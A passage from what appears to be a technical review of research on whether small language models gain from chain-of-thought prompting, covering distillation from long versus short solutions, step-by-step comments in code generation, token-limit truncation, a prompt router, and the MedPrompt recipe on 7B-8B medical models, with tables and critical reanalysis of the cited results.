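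In one comparison, they varied the length of the solutions. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote long solutions, trying different approaches and going back when one failed, while Qwen2.5-32B wrote short, direct ones. In the other, they varied the size of the teacher, using Qwen2.5 72B and 3B. In each comparison, they trained only on problems that both teachers had solved, so that neither set contained wrong answers. They tested every student on GSM8K, MATH and three sets of competition problems. The table shows the average over the five benchmarks.

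| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Difference | 72B teacher | 3B teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | 16.9 | 20.4 | −3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 | 16.5 | 18.5 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | 32.2 | 33.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | 39.7 | 39.4 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 | 32.8 | 31.2 | +1.6 |
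| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | 48.9 | 42.3 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 | 25.6 | 25.1 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | 52.9 | 49.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | 59.5 | 53.0 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 | 57.6 | 53.3 | +4.3 |

All five students up to 3B did better with short solutions, and all five from 7B upward with long ones. The abstract says that students up to 3B also don't consistently benefit from a larger teacher, but the results are less clear. Only the three students of 1.5B or less did better with the small teacher, and both 3B students did slightly better with the 72B one.

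Li and colleagues show that one kind of training works less well than another, not that small models can't use a chain of thought. The small students learned from the short solutions, which are also chains of thought. Karki and colleagues cite the study when they write that small models sometimes struggle with step-by-step prompting, but it didn't compare prompts.

Length seems to be part of the problem. Qwen2.5-3B was less accurate after training on long solutions than after training on short ones, and its answers averaged 3,385 tokens instead of 576. In one example it kept repeating thoughts and never stopped. The tokens whose rank changed most during training included "wait" and "But", which suggests that the student models learned the style of careful reasoning more readily than the reasoning itself.

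Li and colleagues suspect that lack of knowledge is another cause. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in mathematics, lost much less from long solutions than the ordinary 1.5B model, which is good evidence that 3B isn't a fixed limit. The base models they tested generally had a larger gap than the instruct models, so earlier training matters as well as size.

Some of the individual differences depend partly on a few problems or on which teacher wrote the solutions. One of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems but counts for a fifth of the average, so one problem moves a student's average by 0.7 points. Two AIME problems account for 1.3 of the 3.1 points that Qwen2.5-3B lost with long solutions. When a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long solutions, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 33.3%, slightly more than with short ones, while Qwen2.5-3B fell to 33.5%.

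The training may also have worked poorly for some student models. In three of the four conditions, the 8B Llama scored lower than the 3B Llama, although Srivastava and colleagues found that the 8B model scored 10 points higher on GSM8K without this training. But the switch from short to long solutions between 3B and 7B occurs in both families, so it probably isn't only noise.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues mixed one part long solutions with four parts short ones. Trained on this mix, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9%, compared with 43.4% for short solutions alone, and wrote 1,249 tokens per answer. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 33.1% to 35.1%. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportion worked about as well. The researchers found the best proportion for Qwen2.5-3B on the same five benchmarks they used to measure its gain, so the reported gain may be somewhat too high.

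Karki and colleagues found similar results with even smaller models. They trained the 135M and 360M SmolLM2 models on 25,000 examples from either Orca-Math, which contains school word problems, or OpenR1-Math, which contains longer reasoning about harder problems. They then tested the models on EasyMath, their own set of simple problems.

| Model | Before | After Orca-Math | After OpenR1-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
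| SmolLM2-135M | 24.1% | 42.2% | 33.2% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 46.2% | 61.1% | 46.5% |

The datasets differ in subject as well as length, and Orca-Math's problems are closer to the test, so the longer reasoning may not be the cause. Training also made the 135M model worse at problems without a solution. It correctly answered "undefined" on 7 of 10 such problems before training, and on none of them after two rounds of training on Orca-Math.

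### Reasoning models on easy problems

Karki and colleagues found that small models trained for reasoning did no better than ordinary models of the same size. They tested 23 models, with 14M to 4B parameters, on EasyMath. Its 13 categories range from basic arithmetic ("Add 7 and 6 together") to problems with several steps, such as finding the price of a $40 shirt after discounts of 20% and then 10%.

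| Model | Type | EasyMath (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AceMath-1.5B | specialized in mathematics | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | specialized in mathematics | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | general | 93.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | reasoning | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | reasoning | 87.9 |

The two reasoning models came last. Karki and colleagues infer that reasoning through a problem isn't enough to make a small model unusually accurate. But they also note that the ordinary models in this comparison write steps too. The result is therefore evidence about the extra training that produces long chains of reasoning, not about whether a small model needs steps at all.

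The test is also too easy to reveal much of an advantage. The general Qwen2.5-1.5B already scored 100% in six of the 13 categories. Nearly all of DeepScaleR's deficit comes from two categories. It scored 48% against 64% on calculations with large numbers, and 80% against 100% on problems without a solution. That second category has only ten problems but counts as much as one with 50, so two wrong answers lowered DeepScaleR's average by 1.5 points. On problems with several steps, where reasoning should matter most, it scored 92% against 88%, a difference of one problem in 25.

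The distilled model did worse than the general one across more categories, including geometry (84% against 100%) and multi-step problems (80% against 88%). These results show no sign that a 1.5B reasoning model's longer answers are worthwhile for everyday arithmetic, though the result could differ on harder problems.

EasyMath also includes an older base model, Pythia-1.4B, that did benefit from a step-by-step prompt. Its score rose from 16.8% to 22.9% when the prompt ended with a promise to reason step by step. On word problems it rose from 6% to 28%, but on basic arithmetic it fell from 60% to 50%. This fits the idea that asking for steps matters more when a model hasn't learned to write them unasked. The scoring may have exaggerated the gain, though. The evaluation program searches the whole response for the correct answer, so a longer response has more chances to contain it by accident.

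*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) examines what limits small reasoning models on harder problems. It tests Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B and three models from Google's Gemma 4 family. Each model gets 16 attempts at each of 93 competition problems, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. The analysis keeps only the problems that a model solves in 4 to 12 of its attempts, so that the model can solve them but not reliably.

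The paper discusses two possible explanations for the failures. A small model may not detect that its approach is failing and so never change course, or it may lack information that it can't recover by reasoning for longer. The paper's title suggests the second explanation, which would also fit Li and colleagues' finding that prior training in mathematics made long solutions easier to learn from. If that explanation is right, small models that already write out their steps would gain more from outside information than from a longer chain of thought.

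## Step-by-step prompts for small coding models

Step-by-step prompts can fail in coding in ways that hardly matter in arithmetic, because the model has to turn its steps into a program that runs, and the steps and the program usually share one output of limited length. *Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026) reports that step-by-step prompts made one small model much worse at coding but made its base version much better.

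The researchers tested two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5B parameters and DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3B, each in a base and an instruct version. The step-by-step prompt was the direct prompt with the Python comment "# Think step by step before implementing" added on a line before the problem. All models used greedy decoding and could write at most 512 tokens. They then added the 7B and 14B Qwen models and a base version of CodeLlama-7B. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval.

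| Model | Type | Parameters | Direct (%) | Step-by-step (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | base | 1.5B | 9.8 | 23.2 | +13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | base | 7B | 17.7 | 34.1 | +16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | base | 14B | 15.9 | 44.5 | +28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | instruct | 1.5B | 64.6 | 49.4 | −15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | instruct | 7B | 84.1 | 83.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | instruct | 14B | 84.1 | 86.6 | +2.4 |
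| DeepSeek-Coder | base | 1.3B | 9.1 | 6.7 | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | instruct | 1.3B | 67.7 | 65.9 | −1.8 |
| CodeLlama | base | 7B | 31.1 | 24.4 | −6.7 |

The 1.5B instruct model's loss of 15.2 points is 25 problems out of 164, and in a paired test the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is below 0.1%. The evidence from other benchmarks is weaker. The same model lost 3.6 points on MBPP (p = 0.012) and 2.6 on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems (p = 0.112). The paper makes 16 such comparisons and doesn't correct for multiple testing. If the prompt had no effect, at least one of 16 independent comparisons would have p = 0.012 or lower about 18% of the time.

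### Why the base models gained

The base models' gains are poor evidence about reasoning, because their direct scores are far too low. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) lists HumanEval scores of 43.9%, 61.6% and 64.0% for the same three base models, and 34.8% for DeepSeek's 1.3B base model. In Ghoshal and colleagues' experiment, none of the four reached those scores even with the step-by-step prompt. The 1.5B instruct model's baseline of 64.6% in the table looks normal, since it is close to the 65.9% that Zi, Menon and Guha measured in *More Than a Score* (2025).

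The way the base models' outputs ended probably explains much of this. A base model may keep writing functions after the one requested until it reaches the length limit, so evaluation programs for HumanEval usually cut the output where the first function ends. Without that cut, Python can't run a correct function followed by half a line of something else. With the direct prompt, 48.2% of the 1.5B base model's outputs hit the limit, and about 1% of those passed. The added comment lowered the share that hit the limit to 38.4% and shortened the average output from 317 to 253 tokens.

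Ghoshal and colleagues also tried ten other one-line comments on 82 of the HumanEval problems, and the 1.5B base model did better with every one of them than with no comment. The best was "# Use type hints throughout", which raised the score from 4.9% to 22.0%, compared with 15.9% for the step-by-step comment. Type hints state what kind of value a variable holds, and asking for them doesn't ask for any reasoning. The base models' gains therefore don't show that a chain of thought helped them.

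### Truncated programs and wrong programs

The instruct model rarely hit the limit without the comment, so its loss needs a different explanation. The researchers recorded each output's length and whether it was truncated, meaning that it reached 512 tokens without a complete block of code. The counts in this table are calculated from their percentages.

| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, instruct | Direct | Step-by-step |
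|---|---|---|
| Average output | 227 tokens | 339 tokens |
| Truncated | 1.2% (2 of 164) | 9.1% (15 of 164) |
| Correct among truncated | 0% | 0% |
| Correct among finished | 66.7% (108 of 162) | 52.3% (78 of 149) |

So the comment did two kinds of damage. More programs ran out of room, and the programs that were finished were more often wrong. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, give a formula that separates the two:

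accuracy = F × a + (1 − F) × b,

where F is the share of outputs that finish within the limit, a is the accuracy of those that finish and b is the accuracy of those that don't. Here b is zero. The direct prompt gives 0.988 × 66.7% = 65.9%, and the step-by-step prompt gives 0.909 × 52.3% = 47.6%, a gap of 18.3 points.

If only truncation had changed, accuracy would have fallen to 0.909 × 66.7% = 60.6%, a loss of 5.3 points. The lower quality of the finished programs accounts for the other 13 points. If we change quality first, truncation accounts for 4.1 points and quality for 14.1. Either way, truncation explains about a quarter of the gap.

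Ghoshal and colleagues attribute roughly a third of the 15.2-point headline gap to truncation, based on a truncation loss of about 5 points. But the truncation figures imply 108 and 78 solved problems, while the headline scores correspond to 106 and 81. Greedy decoding should give the same output each time, so the two sets of numbers probably come from separate runs or different ways of scoring. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

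The split also assumes that the 15 truncated problems were as easy as the rest. They may well have been harder, in which case the model would have failed more of them anyway and truncation lowered its score by less than 4 points. At most, the model could have solved all 15 without truncation, which would have added 9.1 points, half of the gap.

A second inconsistency could raise the estimate. To explain why the 14B instruct model avoids the harm, the paper says that 71.7% of its truncated outputs still contain a complete code block. The appendix's definition of "truncated" excludes such outputs, so the paper must be using the word here for any output that reached 512 tokens. If some of the 1.5B model's outputs also reached the limit after a first code block, the table counts them as finished, even if the model would have gone on to correct its code.

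### When truncation is nearly the whole cause

A token limit can lower a method's score by cutting off its reasoning before it reaches an answer. Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K in its "thinking" mode, which writes a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and its non-thinking mode, which skips the chain. With a limit of 512 tokens, the thinking mode scored 56.9% and the non-thinking mode 93.1%. Only 37.4% of the long chains finished within the limit, but 99.0% of those gave the right answer. The unfinished chains were marked correct 31.8% of the time, mostly because the scoring program took the last number in the text as the answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens the two modes were level, although the thinking mode used nearly five times as many tokens.

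The 99.0% figure is inflated because short chains tend to come from easy problems. The non-thinking mode also averaged 152 tokens per answer, enough to write out some steps, so this compares long reasoning with short reasoning. Still, Qwen3-8B failed mainly because it ran out of tokens, whereas the 1.5B coding model made mistakes even when it had enough.

A low token limit can reduce larger models' scores more if they reason at greater length. At 512 tokens, a 27B Qwen3.5 model scored 18.4% with thinking and 95.5% without. A fixed limit can therefore reverse the apparent relation between model size and the benefit of reasoning. Debates can also reach a token limit, because each agent has to read the others' answers.

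Nie and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by passing the unfinished chain to a second call, which had its own token budget and only had to write the answer. On 106 competition problems where Qwen3-8B's chains had all been cut off at 1,024 tokens, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 35.8%.

Separate token limits for reasoning and answering don't always help a small model. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct 200 tasks in which it had to choose one of a few functions and fill in its arguments. The model could reason for a set number of tokens and then always had up to 256 more for the answer.

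| Tokens of reasoning | Qwen2.5, 1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5, 7B (%) | Phi-3-mini, 3.8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 40.5 | 29.5 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 36.0 | 74.5 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 18.0 | 66.5 |

A sentence or so of reasoning helped all three models a great deal. It reduced how often the 1.5B model chose a wrong function from 30.5% of tasks to 1.5%. With 256 tokens of reasoning, the model chose a wrong function in 28.0% of tasks and named a function that wasn't on the list in another 18.0%. For example, it called `photosynthesis.process` for a question about the weather.

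Qi treats the collapse as a failure of reasoning, and notes that both Qwen models used every token they were allowed, at every limit up to 512. This suggests that the models may have finished the task early and continued into unrelated text right before the answer, which could explain part of the collapse. Phi-3-mini, which often stopped by itself, never scored lower with reasoning than without it. Whatever the cause, the answers got worse even though they had enough room, as did the finished programs in Ghoshal and colleagues' test.

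### Why finished programs might get worse

Ghoshal and colleagues suspect that the instruct model treats the comment as an instruction to explain itself, and that the explanation interferes with the code, but they don't break the failures down by error type. *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (2026), a set of quantum-programming tasks, suggests a more specific possibility. Across 16 models, step-by-step prompts led to 245 NameErrors, against 61 for prompts with five examples. The models may have named variables in their reasoning and then used them in the code without defining them. The problem wasn't limited to small models, as GPT-5.5 scored 3.7 points lower with the step-by-step prompt than with its best other prompt. NameErrors are easy to catch by running the code.

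The comment barely changed the length of the DeepSeek instruct model's outputs, which averaged 169 tokens without it and 171 with it. Ghoshal and colleagues think DeepSeek may have trained the model on examples with little text around the code, so that it writes only code whatever the comment asks for. This would explain the similar lengths, but other differences between the two models might too, and the researchers had no access to the training data.

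### What the models register, and a router for 12 prompts

The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models. A model processes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations for every token. The 1.5B Qwen has 28 layers and DeepSeek has 24. The researchers trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell from the last token's activations whether the prompt contained the step-by-step comment. In all four small models, the classifiers were over 90% accurate by the first layer and reached 100% within the first 10 to 15% of the layers.

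The signal is just as clear in DeepSeek, which ignores the comment, so the signal can't explain why Qwen's code gets worse. It is also easy to detect, because the two prompts for each problem always differ by the same line of text. The accuracy figures may also be too high, because the paper describes training the classifier on all the HumanEval and MBPP problems and mentions no separate test problems. That makes 1,328 prompts, each described by 1,536 numbers in Qwen and 2,048 in DeepSeek. With more numbers than prompts, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of prompts it was trained on.

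The activations have a more practical use in the router, a small network that picks a prompt for each problem. It chooses among 12 styles:

- no comment at all
- three requests for reasoning: think step by step, plan first, or break the problem into sub-problems
- two about quality or expertise: "As an expert Python programmer" and production-ready code
- six requests about the code: keep it simple, mind edge cases, be efficient, pass all tests, handle all inputs, or use type hints.

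To train the router, the researchers ran all 12 styles on half of the problems and recorded which ones led to a correct program. The router learned to predict which styles would succeed from the activations in the model's third layer when the model reads the problem without a comment. For a new problem, it picks the style with the highest predicted chance of success. This takes 84 milliseconds, compared with about 2.6 seconds to generate the program. The table shows pass@1 on the other half of the problems.

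| Model | Benchmark | Direct | Step-by-step | Router | Best fixed style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, instruct | HumanEval | 47.6 | 34.1 | 53.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instruct | MBPP | 52.4 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, base | HumanEval | 4.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 22.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, base | MBPP | 44.8 | 48.0 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B, instruct | HumanEval | 51.2 | 51.2 | 51.2 | 53.7 |
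| DeepSeek 1.3B, instruct | MBPP | 48.0 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B, base | HumanEval | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B, base | MBPP | 2.0 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 9.2 |

The router scored below the best fixed style in all eight rows. Ghoshal and colleagues stress that the difference is statistically significant in only one row, the base Qwen on MBPP. But the HumanEval half has only 82 problems, and the 95% interval for the router's 53.7% runs from 42.9% to 64.0%, so the test could easily miss a real difference. The router clearly beat the step-by-step prompt only in the first row, and in three rows it did worse than adding no comment.

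They also write that the router saves users from comparing styles, but its training data comes from comparing them. Someone who has run 12 styles on half of the problems can use the one that did best. However, the winning style in the last column was picked after the results were known, so a style chosen on the training half might do slightly worse.

A better router could help somewhat. The instruct Qwen solved 78.0% of HumanEval problems with at least one of the 12 styles. But that is a pass@12 score, and 12 slightly different attempts would solve more problems than one even if no style suited any problem better than another.

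The last row is hard to reconcile with the main results. DeepSeek's base model solved 2.0% of this half of MBPP with the direct prompt, but 29.8% of the full set in the main experiment. For both scores to be right, it would have had to solve about 58% of the other half, which is implausible given that the two halves contain similar problems. The step-by-step comment also raised the model's score by 5.2 points in this run but lowered it by 2.2 points in the main experiment. The finding that DeepSeek is insensitive to the prompt is therefore better supported for its instruct model than for its base model.

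The harm to the instruct Qwen depends on the comment's wording, since only the step-by-step comment caused a large loss. "# Plan your solution before coding" also asks for reasoning, but the model scored 48.8% with it, about the same as with no comment. It scored 43.9% when asked to break the problem into sub-problems.

### Other coding models

The reversal between base and instruct models has so far appeared in only one model family, and other studies don't support the idea that the harm disappears as models grow. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) added "Let's think step by step" to the problems in six Python benchmarks, and also tried plans written by GPT-5 Mini and long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the average pass@1 of four instruct models.

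| Model | Direct | Step-by-step | GPT-5 Mini's plan | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44.7 | 43.6 | 49.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 56.8 | 55.1 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 56.9 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 60.0 | 54.3 | 61.6 | 59.9 |

The two Qwen3 models, which activate only 3B and 35B of their parameters for each token, lost the most. The 7B model's average combines very different results. It gained 0.6 points on HumanEval, lost 6.6 on MBPP and gained 13.3 on MHPP, a set of harder problems. Its HumanEval result was similar to that of the 7B model in Ghoshal and colleagues' test.

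The 7B model gained far more from reasoning that a stronger model had written. Part of that gain comes from the stronger model's skill, since a good plan can contain most of the solution. But it also shows that a 7B model can follow a chain of thought that it couldn't have written. *Chain-of-Thought in Neural Code Generation* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) had found the same with older models of 0.3B to 7B. Most wrote poor chains, but all improved when given good ones. Plans from a 7B model fine-tuned for the purpose raised the 6B CodeT5+ from 26.2% to 42.7% on HumanEval. When Jin and colleagues gave newer models plans from another fine-tuned 7B model, most scored lower than with no plan, probably because the plans were no better than what the newer models could work out themselves.

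Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering*, found that a step-by-step prompt helped slightly, raising the average score of eight models of 7B to 34B by 1.5 points on a version of HumanEval with more tests and by 2.7 on a similar version of MBPP. They dropped the three smallest of their original 11 models. The 1B Llama-3.2 and the 3B StarCoder2 often failed to produce the required format, and Qwen3-1.7B used far more tokens than the others. The average therefore leaves out models of around 1.5B, the size at which Ghoshal and colleagues found the largest loss.

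### A rerun that would separate the causes

The obvious next experiment is to repeat the 1.5B instruct test with a limit of 2,048 tokens. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) found that raising the limit from 256 to 2,048 tokens improved the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 44% to 100% on problems with an unfamiliar logical operator. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends counting the outputs that hit the limit before trusting any score.

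Under greedy decoding, a higher limit should change only the outputs that the old limit cut off. If all 15 truncated programs turned out correct, the model would solve 93 problems with the comment, still well short of the 108 it solved without the comment. If it solved more than 93, that would mean the old limit had also cut off some outputs that the paper counts as finished.

If a gap remains, a second run is needed in which the model writes its reasoning in one call and the program in another, with the reasoning included in the second prompt. If the programs improve, the problem is mixing prose and code in one output; otherwise, the problem is the reasoning itself.

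## A medical prompt recipe built for GPT-4, tried on 7B and 8B models

MedPrompt is a recipe Microsoft researchers developed for prompting GPT-4 on multiple-choice exams. It is a good test of the claim that small models don't benefit from complex prompts, because several groups have measured its parts one at a time. The results conflict. In one study, an 8B model did best without the recipe's worked examples, but in another, the same model gained 17 points on the same exam when a much larger model wrote the examples.

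### How the recipe works

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes MedPrompt, which starts from a set of training questions with known answers. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought for each question and picks an answer. The program stores the question and the chain if the answer is right, and discards both if it is wrong. One question was which muscle could help correct a marathon runner's rib problem. GPT-4 wrote that the main muscle involved wasn't among the options, and chose the pectoralis minor because it attaches to the third to fifth ribs.

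An embedding model also turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers. Questions on similar topics get vectors that point in similar directions, so the program can measure the similarity of two questions with vectors u and v as

u · v / (|u| |v|).

For each new question, the program then:

1. finds the five stored questions with the most similar vectors
2. puts them in the prompt, with their chains and answers, before the new question
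3. shuffles the new question's answer options and has GPT-4 write a chain and an answer, five times in all, with a new order each time
4. converts the chosen letters back to the options they stood for and keeps the most common one.

Shuffling the answer options helps because models tend to favor certain letters. If a model picks A whenever it can't answer a question, shuffling spreads those picks over different options, but when it can answer, it still picks the right option after the letter changes.

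Nori and colleagues added the parts one by one on MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 34B model Yi in a peer-reviewed *Scientific Reports* paper, *OpenMedLM* (2024). The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Part added | GPT-4 | Yi, 34B |
|---|---|---|
| Five random examples | +2.2 | +3.1 |
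| Chains of thought in the examples | +3.4 | +5.1 |
| Similar examples instead of random ones | about +1 | +2.9 |
| Voting over shuffled options | +2.2 | +3.1 |
| Final accuracy | 90.2% | 72.6% |

The "about +1" is an estimate, found by subtracting the other three parts' 7.8 points from the whole recipe's gain of roughly 9 points over a simple prompt. Nori and colleagues caution that the gains depend on the order in which they added the parts.

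Both experiments added the chains of thought on top of the examples, so they don't show whether the models needed the examples or whether a plain step-by-step prompt would have worked as well. Yi is also well above 10B, and GPT-4 wrote the chains in its examples, so the replication doesn't test whether a small model can write its own.

### An 8B model that did best without examples

*Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous, self-published manuscript marked as under review for the 2026 ICLR conference, includes a step-by-step prompt without examples. It tests one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on MedQA.

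| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 47.4 |
| Five random examples, no chains | 41.7 |
| Step-by-step, no examples | 64.0 |
| Five random examples with chains | 60.7 |
| Five similar examples with chains | 61.3 |
| One similar example with chain | 57.2 |

In MedPrompt's own order, random examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, reasoning chains then raised it by 19.1, and similar examples added another 0.6, for a total gain of 14 points. But the step-by-step prompt alone scored 2.7 points higher than the five similar examples with chains, so someone who tested only MedPrompt's steps would have missed the better prompt.

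Voting over five shuffled orders raised accuracy from 62.8% to 64.8%. It was tested only without examples and on just 500 questions, so the net gain was ten questions, which could easily be chance. The complete recipe, with both examples and voting, was never run.

The number of questions behind the other scores is unclear. The manuscript mentions MedQA's test split, which has 1,273 questions, but a footnote gives "more than 14000". The table reports its six scores to two decimals, and none matches a whole number of correct answers out of 1,273, so the footnote is probably right. With 14,000 questions, the noise is about as large as the 0.6-point gain from similar examples and much smaller than the 2.7-point loss from examples.

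The score for the bare question looks too low. Bayarri-Planas, Gururajan and Garcia-Gasulla (2024), in *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval*, measured 63.7% for Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA without examples, apparently by comparing the probabilities of the option letters. The manuscript's step-by-step prompt scored almost exactly the same. Much of the 16.6-point gain from that prompt may therefore come from answers that were easier for the scoring program to read.

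### The same recipe with other examples

In a paper accepted by an AI conference in 2025, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues tested the parts of MedPrompt on Aloe, an 8B Llama 3 model fine-tuned for medicine. They used four sets of medical questions: MedQA, CareQA (5,621 questions from a Spanish exam), MedMCQA (4,183 questions from Indian entrance exams) and 1,089 questions from MMLU. The table gives accuracy in percent. Some rows are calculated from the changes in accuracy that the paper reports.

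| Aloe, 8B | CareQA | MedMCQA | MedQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.6 | 58.9 | 62.5 | 72.8 |
| Step-by-step | 65.1 | 55.1 | 64.3 | 72.9 |
| with five votes | 67.6 | 56.8 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| with shuffled options | 68.5 | 58.9 | 65.1 | 75.6 |
| with five similar examples | 68.7 | 59.6 | 69.6 | 75.6 |

As in MedPrompt, the model wrote the reasoning chains in its own examples. These examples added 4.6 points on MedQA and less than 1 point on the other sets, and they never noticeably lowered scores. The full recipe gained 7.2 points over a direct answer on MedQA, not far below GPT-4's gain of 9, but only 0.6 to 2.8 points on the other three sets. On CareQA and MedMCQA, the step-by-step prompt had lowered scores, and much of the gain from voting and shuffling only made up for that loss.

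The researchers then replaced the self-written examples with ones from stronger models, chosen from a larger pool of training questions. Average accuracy over the four datasets rose by a further 2.5 points when the 70B Llama-3.1 wrote the reasoning chains, and by 3.6 points when DeepSeek-R1 wrote them. Both models used the same pool, so the 1.1-point difference comes from the chains themselves. The other 2.5 points could come from the larger pool, the stronger model's chains or both.

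They also tried examples in the style of tree of thoughts, in which a model proposes several possible next steps, rates them and continues from the most promising. Here, the 70B model only wrote a discussion among three imaginary experts, and no program searched through alternatives. These examples raised scores by 1.3 points on average, about half as much as ordinary chains written by the same model. The examples did slightly better than ordinary chains on MedQA and worse on the other three sets. So the more elaborate format had no clear advantage for an 8B model, though this is only weak evidence about a real tree search.

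With DeepSeek-R1's examples and 20 votes per question, general-purpose models improved a great deal:

| Model | Parameters | Average without recipe (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 67.0 | +8.7 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B | 67.2 | +11.4 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1 | 70B | 80.8 | +5.5 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 80.3 | +4.7 | 24% |

The small models gained about twice as many points as the large ones, but they also had more errors to fix, and the recipe removed a similar share of errors at both sizes. Both results contradict the idea that only large models benefit from such a recipe. On MedQA, Llama-3.1-8B reached 81.1%, about what GPT-4 scored in 2023 with five plain examples.

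The recipe gets 20 answers and the baseline gets one, so their budgets aren't matched. But voting can't explain most of the gain on MedQA. For Aloe, 20 votes with shuffling and no examples scored 5.2 points above a direct answer, while the full recipe raised Llama's score by 17.4 points. The examples probably supplied medical facts as well as a way of reasoning. Bayarri-Planas and colleagues suggest that the examples make up for a small model's limited knowledge, so part of the gain may come from looking things up.

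### A 4B medical model that favored option A

In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report that step-by-step prompting and adding examples to the prompt both lowered accuracy. They gave all 4,183 MedMCQA questions to MedGemma-4B, Google's medical model, with greedy decoding and a limit of 256 tokens.

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Answered A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 47.6 | 45.9 |
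| Step-by-step | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Three examples | 35.7 | 76.0 |
| Three examples with chains | 40.8 | 68.4 |

Option A was correct for only 32.2% of the questions. The samples are large enough to rule out chance, but marking errors may explain part of the loss from the step-by-step prompt. The marking program took the first valid letter in a response as the answer. In one published example, the response discusses the options in order, starting with "A) Tuberculosis", and runs out of tokens before concluding, so the program recorded A. Sadanandan and Behzadan note that at most 2.5% of responses had no readable answer, but that figure doesn't include responses where the program read a letter from the wrong place.

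The 11.9-point loss from examples without chains is harder to explain this way, since the model only had to answer with a letter. It seems more likely that the examples strengthened a real bias toward A.

Voting also helped this model. On 1,000 questions, each asked with the options in four different orders, accuracy averaged 45.1% for a single order and reached 49.0% with voting. In another of the paper's experiments, the program may have compared some answers with the wrong letters. That experiment showed a far larger effect of order, with accuracy falling to 20.2% when every option moved by one place, which is below the 25% expected from guessing and hard to reconcile with the 45.1%. The paper's headline finding that shuffling changed 59% of answers comes from the same experiment and is therefore doubtful.

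### Why examples might hurt

*Small Model Syndrome* attributes the harm to noise, arguing that an 8B model can't ignore irrelevant material in its examples. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the main problem, since in the manuscript's results five examples lowered the score by less than one example did (2.7 points versus 6.8).

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested distraction more directly in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*. They gave models eight worked logic problems as examples, then added irrelevant facts to them and shuffled their sentences, without changing the reasoning or answers. The table shows the models' percent accuracy on new problems.

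| Model | Problems | No examples | Clean examples | Cluttered examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, 4B | medium | 65.5 | 85.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | medium | 57.3 | 72.9 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3.1, 70B | medium | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| Gemma-4, 4B | hard | 61.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | hard | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1, 70B | hard | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |

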